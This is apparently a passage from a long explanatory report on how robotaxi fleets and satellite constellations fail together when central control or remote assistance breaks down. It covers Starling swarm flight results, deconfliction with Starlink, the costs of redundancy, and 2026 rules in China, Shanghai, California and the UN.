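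If the company assigned one cell to each district, a failure would put all 100 affected cars on the same streets. If each cell's cars worked across the whole city instead, the affected cars would be spread out and other traffic could get round them more easily, but every failure would affect every district.

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services have run services in cells for years. The closest proposal for road vehicles covered so far is Vivek and colleagues' plan for separate networks, which they tested only in a model of intrusions. The cells would also need separate software releases, or a bad server update could take down all ten.

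### Driving without help from the centre

Keeping spare remote-assistance staff is the most direct protection against a request backlog like San Francisco's, and sharing staff between cities reduces the cost. Suppose ten cities each receive four requests a minute and each have five agents who can answer one request a minute. If requests in one city jump to 15 a minute, its own agents fall behind by ten a minute. If all 50 agents can answer requests from any city, they receive 51 a minute and fall behind by only one. Pooling helps with a local blackout but not with the failure of a national mobile network, which would raise demand everywhere.

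Building cars that need less help costs less than hiring more staff. SiliconANGLE quotes Waymo executives as saying that their system makes real-time driving decisions "entirely onboard". This protects a car from a slow or broken connection mid-turn. Events in San Francisco showed that onboard driving isn't enough, because a car that can drive itself may still have a rule that requires it to wait for an answer from staff.

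A car can also store copies of its map and its permissions, such as the streets and hours in which it may operate. These copies go out of date, like a navigation satellite's stored predictions, so they need a time limit. A limit of half an hour would cover most trips. A road may close during that time, so the car should rely on its sensors over its map when they disagree.

A car's response to a lost link could then depend on how long the link has been down. The car ignores a gap of a few seconds, as in a tunnel. After about a minute, it stops accepting new passengers but finishes its current trip, and it parks when its permissions expire. If 500 cars lose contact together, they shouldn't all look for parking at once. If each picks a random moment within 20 minutes, about 25 start looking each minute.

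This timetable is a proposal. The stoppages in San Francisco, Wuhan and Cruise's fleet show the harm from depending on the centre, but a fleet driving safely through an outage would be stronger evidence. A company could get that evidence by deliberately disconnecting a few cars with safety drivers on board, then a larger group.

### Safe mode and the no-command timer

A spacecraft in safe mode typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and listens for commands through an antenna that doesn't need precise pointing. This is similar to a car pulling onto the shoulder, except that the spacecraft can't stop, because its speed keeps it in orbit.

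A satellite that receives no commands can't tell whether its operators are silent or its receiver is broken. Many spacecraft therefore carry a timer that restarts with every valid command. If the timer runs out, after hours or days depending on the mission, the spacecraft responds as if the fault is on board and tries remedies in turn, such as switching to a backup receiver or restarting its computer.

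If a constellation's control centre is down for longer than such timers run, hundreds of healthy satellites may start switching receivers or entering safe mode within hours of each other. Operators can avoid this by making the timers longer than any likely outage, or by setting them to different lengths. But a longer timer leaves a satellite with a broken receiver out of contact for longer.

The closest thing to parking in orbit is a formation whose members will not collide even if nobody controls them. NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites launched in July 2023, has flown one. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2024) report in *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* that the satellites first flew in a line, 60 to 100 kilometres apart, and manoeuvred weekly to keep their spacing. In March 2024 three of them moved to put the swarm into this kind of formation, known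 as passive safety ellipses.

In this arrangement, a neighbour seems to circle around the satellite's line of flight. Its vertical distance is roughly A cos θ and its sideways distance B sin θ, where θ completes a full circle each orbit. When one distance is zero the other is at its largest, so the two satellites never come closer than the smaller of A and B, even if one drifts along the track until it is level with the other. Drag and the Earth's uneven gravity slowly distort the pattern, and the pattern does not protect against satellites outside the formation.

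### How Starling coped with a damaged satellite

The Starling satellites, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, test whether a group can communicate, navigate, plan observations and manoeuvre with little help from the ground.

One of the four satellites, Starling-1, soon had a propellant leak and a radio fault. The leak lowered its orbit and left it more than 3,000 kilometres from the other three, which manoeuvred to close the gap. NASA says that when one satellite's radio link to the ground failed, the team could still send it commands through a neighbouring satellite.

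The four Starling satellites degraded gracefully as a group, but only up to a point. Miller and colleagues found that files larger than about 50 kilobytes often didn't arrive properly over the links between satellites. Starling-1 therefore never received the software for the autonomy experiment, and the other three ran the experiment without it. In September 2025 NASA reported that the swarm could now share large files by splitting them into small pieces, and could pass on software updates. This makes it easier to reach a damaged satellite, but it also means a bad update could spread between satellites without going through the ground, so each satellite should check an update before installing it.

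In the autonomy experiment, the satellites measured electrons in the upper atmosphere from GPS signals. Each shared its data with the others and computed which signals the group should observe. Miller and colleagues count the satellites as agreeing when all of them have the same plan. In one test period, the three agreed in only 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, about a third of the time. But after a disagreement they took two seconds on average to agree again, and 46 seconds at worst, well within the goal of five minutes. Brief disagreements do no harm when the satellites are choosing what to measure, but for a collision avoidance manoeuvre they would have to agree before any of them fired a thruster.

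### Manoeuvre plans that never flew

The manoeuvring experiment did worse. NASA limited the on-board software's plans for routine station-keeping to 0.6 metres per second of speed change, and a person on the ground had to check each plan for collisions and approve it. The first plan, on 1 February 2024, called for 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit. Later plans also exceeded the limits. Engineers traced part of the trouble to an error in how the navigation software converted between coordinate systems, and bypassed it by using the GPS receiver's own solution. The plans then met the limits, but a test with real commanding switched off showed that the software would have sent the commands at the wrong time.

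The Starling spacecraft flew no autonomous plan in the main mission, which ended in May 2024. In *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, Benz attributes this to timing problems and calls general-purpose formation control software the biggest remaining need. NASA's later overview says the experiment demonstrated "execution" of autonomously planned manoeuvres, but the detailed flight results don't support that for the main mission.

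The safeguards worked, though. A simple limit on speed change rejected plans from a much more complicated program, and the dry run caught the timing fault before it could move a satellite.

Starling also tested a fallback for losing GPS, in which the satellites work out their orbits from star-tracker images of each other. *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* (2024) reports that the other satellites were much dimmer than expected and that the first orbit estimate took five orbits, against a goal of two. Miller and colleagues describe a 36-hour test with flight images, processed on the ground with simulated links between satellites. The position uncertainty was one to two kilometres, which is good enough to keep a satellite roughly in position but poor for avoiding collisions.

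SmallSat News (August 2026) reported that a newer Starling payload had updated the trajectories of more than 200 other objects on its own.

### Coordinating with Starlink

According to SpaceNews, NASA originally planned to put Starling at 555 kilometres, an altitude Starlink already used, but its collision experts advised going 10 kilometres higher. Starling's satellites still passed near Starlink's, and both groups were designed to plan their own manoeuvres.

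Under an existing agreement, NASA announces its satellites' manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to those plans, while SpaceX moves its own satellites out of the way. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, explains that this arrangement fails if both sides decide on manoeuvres only hours ahead, because neither learns the other's plans in time.

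SpaceX and NASA's screening service compares each new trajectory with all the others, ideally within a minute. For each risky pass, an operator can claim responsibility for moving, refuse it or leave the question open. The designers first planned to accept only trajectories free of conflicts. They dropped this plan partly because whichever operator in a conflict sent the next update would have had to move, which would have penalized those who update often. A solar storm could also have caused the service to reject many routine updates at once.

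Voluntary claims of responsibility work better when a control centre fails. If the failed centre's status changes to "refused", the other operator knows that it has to act. The situation is harder when an operator claims responsibility and then loses contact with its satellite. The service keeps the pass marked as unresolved until it receives a new trajectory that removes the risk. The other operator can therefore see that the risk remains, but it still needs a deadline for taking over.

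NASA reported in March 2025 that, in the test, Starling accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre itself to resolve a close approach with a Starlink satellite. This was progress after the failures of 2024, but the 2026 overview calls it a "conjunction simulation test". Hejduk and colleagues had planned to lower the alert threshold so that harmless passes would count, to have people ready with kill switches, and to handle any dangerous pass manually. The result therefore shows that the messages and the manoeuvre can work together, but gives little evidence of how reliably they do so in an emergency. NASA's summaries don't give the number of trials or failures.

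Services like this have since spread. According to Starlink, more than a dozen operators joined a closed trial of SpaceX's platform before the company opened it more widely. The US government's system has offered trial users on-demand screening since 20 May 2025, with results in minutes instead of hours, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Highlights* (2025).

### What the fallbacks cost

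Backup parts add weight and use space and power. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's computer has to fit in the boot and run off the car's battery. It also has to withstand heat and vibration and leave room for luggage, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. A second computer drawing 500 watts for 16 hours a day would use eight kilowatt-hours daily, about 9 percent of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. It would also drain the battery faster in a jam like the one on 4 July.

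Satellite builders can save weight by relying on other satellites for backup. In Starling, for example, one satellite relayed commands for its neighbour. Benz notes that a swarm can continue even if one member stops working.

Every degraded state also needs testing. A car with two computers, two power supplies, two braking systems and two steering systems can lose one part in eight ways and two parts in 28 ways. Testing each of these 36 states in 100 traffic situations takes 3,600 tests, and engineers must repeat many of them when the driving software changes.

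More parts also mean more breakdowns. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives ten hours a day and each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. With one computer per car, about three cars a day lose control. With two per car, about six a day lose one computer and pull over, and almost none lose both. The second computer makes the fleet safer, but the company has twice as many cars to recover.

The fallback can also be faulty. In April 1978 NASA's controllers forgot to send Voyager 2 any commands for a week, so a timer switched the healthy spacecraft to its backup receiver. The backup had a broken part and could barely pick up normal transmissions. Soon after Voyager switched back, the main receiver failed for good, and engineers have had to work around the backup's fault ever since. Using a robotaxi's backup computer regularly, for example to drive on alternate days with the main computer ready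 to take over, would expose such a fault while the main computer still worked.

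## Rules for fleet stoppages in China, California and the United Nations

Until recently, robotaxi companies mostly decided for themselves what a car does when it loses its connection and how many people stand by to help. In 2026 regulators in China, California and the United Nations' vehicle forum took over some of those decisions. Shanghai's rules and much of California's are already in force, but China's national standard and the UN regulation cannot take effect before 2027.

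Most of the new duties apply to a single vehicle, which is enough to prevent some kinds of mass stoppage. If a tester cuts one car's connection and it stops in the fast lane, every identical car will probably do the same. One such test would have exposed the weakness that seems to have stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan, but not the problem in San Francisco, because a single car that requests confirmation gets a quick answer.

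### China's national standard

On 30 July 2026 Chinese regulators issued GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system can ask a driver to take over, but a Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, must manage without one. Companies may not make, sell or import products that break a mandatory standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide on the website NewlyPossible. The guide was compiled using several language models and carries a warning that it is not authoritative.

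Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the standard's main requirements. The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and the standard defines when and how a car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. Independent testers then confirm the manufacturer's claims on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

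The part of the standard most relevant to Wuhan covers lost communication. Shuzhi Yanjiushe reported that the draft completed in June required a car's own system to work out a reasonable response if communication was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, so the requirement probably remains. But neither Internet Info Agency nor Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) mentions the requirement.

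"Reasonable" is also vague and could mean finishing the trip, driving to the shoulder or stopping in lane. February's draft rules for Level 3 cars were more specific. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must use a strategy that can move it to a place where it does not hinder traffic, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). A similar duty for robotaxis would have ruled out many of the stops on Wuhan's ring roads, provided the cars could still steer and detect their surroundings.

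The duty might also have helped in San Francisco, but only if a very late answer counts as failed remote assistance. For a late answer to count, the standard would need to set a time limit after which a car stops waiting and acts on its own.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators first read in August 2026, would also let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend or stop using a risky automated driving system. With that power, authorities could have gone beyond the permit freeze that followed the Wuhan stoppage and suspended any system that shared Baidu's weakness, if they knew which ones did.

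### Shanghai's 15 minutes

Shanghai's new measures for testing and demonstrating automated vehicles took effect on 30 October 2026 and run for five years. If a driverless car breaks down, it must go into a minimal-risk state. If it can't move, the company must send staff within 15 minutes. The consultation draft had allowed two hours.

The draft required the company to send staff to the scene within 15 minutes, but it isn't clear whether they also had to arrive by then. The difference is small when one car breaks down. But in the earlier example of 100 stopped cars and ten crews, every crew could set off within 15 minutes and the last cars would still wait three hours. If staff had to arrive within 15 minutes, the company would need roughly 100 people spread across the right parts of the city.

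The measures also require one remote safety officer per car by default. These officers watch the cars from a distance and can take control in an emergency. A company can apply to use fewer officers, but each may look after at most three cars. Jiangmen, a city in southern China, has the same limit.

Such a ratio is in effect a fleet-level rule, because it limits how long the queue for help can become. If every car asked for help at once, each officer would have three requests, and at one minute each the last car would wait three minutes. Waymo has about one agent for every 43 cars, so it would need about 14 times as many people on duty to meet Shanghai's minimum, although the jobs are not quite the same because Waymo's agents only advise. Such a ratio would also remove much of the saving from not having drivers, so it looks better suited to a trial than to a large commercial fleet. Shanghai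 has separate conditions for commercial service.

More officers do not help if they have lost contact with the cars. The consultation draft required a backup control link for this reason or a similar one, and its vehicle requirements were even more relevant to the Wuhan stoppage. A driverless car's fallback had to be able to change lanes, and the car had to be able to receive emergency instructions from the traffic police. In Wuhan, a lane change could have got a car out of the fast lane, and the police could perhaps have moved others without waiting for Baidu. Police instructions would be an independent override only if they reached the car without passing through the company's servers, and the draft did not specify whether they would.

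Two other clauses in the draft could make a mass stoppage more likely. One let a company add cars to a test fleet without repeating the tests if they had the same hardware, software and operating conditions as approved cars and passed a spot check. This is sensible for ordinary driving, since identical cars drive alike. But each added car also increases the number that could stop at once, and nobody has to examine that risk.

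The other clause required a company to stop its activities if its vehicles' monitoring data became abnormal, and to wait until a technical body confirmed that the data were normal again. All the companies send their data to one city platform. If that platform failed and officials applied the clause strictly, every company in Shanghai might have to suspend service at the same time. This would be much less dangerous than stopping in lane, because the cars could still end their trips in an orderly way.

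After a serious crash or similar event, a company must suspend its activities immediately and report to the authorities. The Shanghai draft's list of such events included anything that caused a "social impact", which would surely have covered 100 cars blocking ring roads. The company had 24 hours to report the event and five days to submit an analysis. The public in Wuhan still has no explanation of what happened there, and the Shanghai draft might not have given them one, because the analysis goes to officials.

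### California's orders to a whole fleet

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. The emergency response rules have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Those rules and Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, together let local emergency officials send a company an electronic order that closes an area to its cars. Any cars already inside must leave.

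California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies two minutes from receiving such a message to direct their fleets out. The limit seems to apply to the company's instruction, not the cars' departure. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department aligned its definition with the law's wording after some commenters objected that its proposal went beyond the law. Under that wording, a company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, so it could meet the deadline while some of its cars remained stuck. If cars do violate an order, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit, depending on the circumstances.

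During the San Francisco blackout, if officials had used an order of this kind to close the streets around the burning substation as soon as the first fire crew arrived, fewer Waymo cars would have got in the way of later crews. By the evening, an order covering the whole blacked-out area might have made things worse, because it would have sent hundreds of cars through dark junctions at once. Under Waymo's rules that evening, many would have stopped to ask for confirmation.

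The order also goes to the company, which has to pass it on. If the fault is in the company's servers or their link to the cars, as it probably was in Wuhan, the order can't get through. A manual override works at the car itself, and the rules require companies to give first responders access to one. Companies' plans for working with responders must also explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

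The company must now answer first responders within 30 seconds. A few people could have handled even the calls that San Francisco's dispatchers made during the blackout, so complying should cost little if those people do nothing else. If they also answer passengers or cars, the next surge will again delay their answers to first responders.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, "when necessary for public safety". A limit on fleet size reduces the number of cars that one fault can stop, but the department lists it as an enforcement tool, so it seems more likely to follow a mass stoppage than to prevent the first one. After the blackout, Koopman and Cummings had instead asked for extra permit conditions that apply automatically as a fleet grows.

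Since 1 July, police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. Covington writes that the company has 72 hours to respond. Such notices suit the school-bus passes, which happened one at a time. In a mass stoppage, police could send dozens of notices about a single cause.

### What California asks before it grants a permit

*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's permit rules, requires a company with driverless cars to monitor them over a "redundant communications network". The company must also describe what backups and driving capabilities are in place after a "loss or degradation of the communication link", and how its staff will deal with cars that have stopped because the network failed.

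If the automated driving system fails, the car must be able to come to a controlled stop. The company must explain how the car will do this, including how it will move "a safe distance from the active travel lanes" to the extent practicable, or keep going until it reaches a place where it can stop.

An application from Baidu would have had to explain why a car that can still steer should stop in a fast lane, which nobody has explained publicly since the Wuhan stoppage. That requirement is valuable, but it requires only a description, so its effect depends on how hard the DMV's reviewers press. The reviewers may consult outside experts. The rules also leave a gap for overloaded staff. In San Francisco the connection apparently worked but the answers came late, so a company could have described its backup network fully without mentioning how many questions its staff could handle.

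The application must describe a safety case that covers functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The first two correspond to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which apply to one vehicle at a time. Hundreds of cars stopping together would fit best under operational safety, but a company or reviewer would have to raise the issue.

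For light vehicles, the rules also require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before commercial service. Waymo's fleet drove that far in about four hours in late 2025. A few test cars can meet this requirement and show how one car drives, but they can't create a queue of several hundred.

The new data reports are more promising. Companies must report vehicle immobilisations, and an applicant for a first permit must summarise those from the previous 12 months. If the reports include exact times and places, the DMV can calculate how many cars were stuck at once, which crash rates don't show. It could then spot a simultaneous stoppage of, say, eight cars before the fleet is large enough for 80 to stop together.

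One clause covers cars that someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases. The manufacturer must not let such a car drive itself until the company has installed every available safety or map update. This keeps old defects off the road but pushes these cars towards identical software. The clause doesn't stop a company like Waymo from keeping part of its own fleet one release behind.

### The UN regulations

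The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains similar rules for countries outside that treaty, including the United States and China, and binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into their own law. China's industry ministry claims its new standard covers all the core technical requirements of the global regulation.

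Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Member countries have six months to object from 30 July 2026, the date of the formal notice (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system, and they must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that they must document a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task.

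In-service reporting comes closest of these duties to covering a fleet, because the manufacturer has to look across all its vehicles. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and much depends on which events must be reported. A vehicle that can't continue must try to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. In July 2026 the working group discussed what counts as failing to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the group's papers, one proposed test is whether the system reached a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case defined.

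By that test, 100 cars could lose their connection and stop in the fast lanes of a ring road without any of them having failed, provided the manufacturer had defined stopping in lane as the response to a lost connection and had persuaded the approval authority to accept it. The event might still be reportable for another reason, such as a collision. The group removed wording about the choice of stopping place from this part of its guidance and agreed to return to cases where that choice may have contributed to a crash.

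### The second phase of the UN's work

The working group has started planning amendments, and several of the proposed topics match what went wrong in Wuhan and San Francisco. A British paper divides remote support into remote driving, remote assistance, remote fleet management and remote termination. Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order. The paper suggests that new requirements could cover how a system performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. That wording would include both a broken link and an overloaded help desk, while California's questions cover only the link.

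A second British paper is about what obligations should apply after a vehicle has stopped. Canada wants to list stopping in lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot as possible resting positions, and to require the system to select one. The manufacturer would then have to justify a choice to stop in lane. The list of work items also includes connectivity, priority vehicles such as ambulances, and driving systems built as a single AI model. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the list includes no item on many vehicles failing together.

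If the UN requires cars to obey remote termination commands, it should also limit how many cars one command can reach. Any fleet-wide stop command should have such a limit.

None of this will be binding soon. Under the proposed mandate, intermediate drafts would be due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Regulation 185 will have taken about a year to go from final draft to entry into force, so at the same pace the last amendments would apply from early 2030. In the United States, the federal road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, including sections on remote assistance and emergency responders, and is collecting comments until July 2027.

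### The rules side by side

In the table, "draft" means that the requirement comes from a draft and the final text may differ.

| | China's national standard | Shanghai | California | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From 1 July 2027 | Since 30 October 2026 | In stages since 28 April 2026 | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| On-board fallback | Minimum risk manoeuvre; own response to lost communication (draft) | Minimal-risk state; ability to change lanes (draft) | Controlled stop, out of the travel lanes if practicable | Mitigated risk condition |
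| Staffing | Covers remote assistance; no ratio reported | One remote officer per car, or per three cars with approval | Qualifications and training | Remote support is a topic for phase two |
| Recovery time | None reported | Staff sent within 15 minutes | 30 seconds to answer responders; two minutes to pass on an order | Duties after a stop are a topic for phase two |
| Authority's override | Suspension of a risky system (draft law) | Police instructions to the car (draft) | Orders to leave or avoid an area; manual override; limits on fleet size or area | Remote termination is a topic for phase two |
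| Fleet-level test | None reported | None in the draft | Not named among the safety case's five areas | None reported |

China's on-board duty is the strongest remedy in the table for a lost connection, if the final text kept it, because it works in every car at once and needs no staff. Shanghai's ratio is the strongest remedy for an overload. California gives officials the best tools for clearing a street, as long as the company can still reach its cars.

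A regulator could test a whole fleet fairly simply by asking a company to show how many of its cars would still be blocking a lane ten minutes after its servers failed, or after a third of a city's traffic lights went dark. The regulator could then set a limit on that number. The company would mostly have to rely on simulation, since a full rehearsal on public roads would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A simulation can miss the same problems the designers overlooked, but a small live exercise at night would partly check its results. The joint exercises that San Francisco has asked for would be a reasonable start.

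### Constellations that lose control

Space law puts most duties on states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes them liable for damage in orbit if they or those companies are at fault. The international Radio Regulations come closer to an override by requiring satellites to have a device that lets the operator switch off their transmissions by command. Switching off transmissions prevents interference but does not move a satellite out of another's way, and it needs the command link that a failing constellation may have lost.

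National licences contain more detailed duties. Since 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their mission. Its December 2022 licence for SpaceX's second-generation satellites also required the company to stop launching if the years that failed satellites would remain in orbit added up to more than 100 across the fleet. If each failed satellite took four years to fall, 25 failures would reach that total.

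If a faulty update disabled thousands of satellites, the failures would exceed the limit at once, but halting launches would not bring the drifting satellites back under control. The limit is better suited to failures that accumulate slowly. A closer equivalent to the rules for cars would require an operator to show that its satellites could keep apart for several days without commands, and to restore control within a fixed time. None of the space rules described here requires this, though an individual licence may, because regulators can attach conditions that aren't in their general rules.
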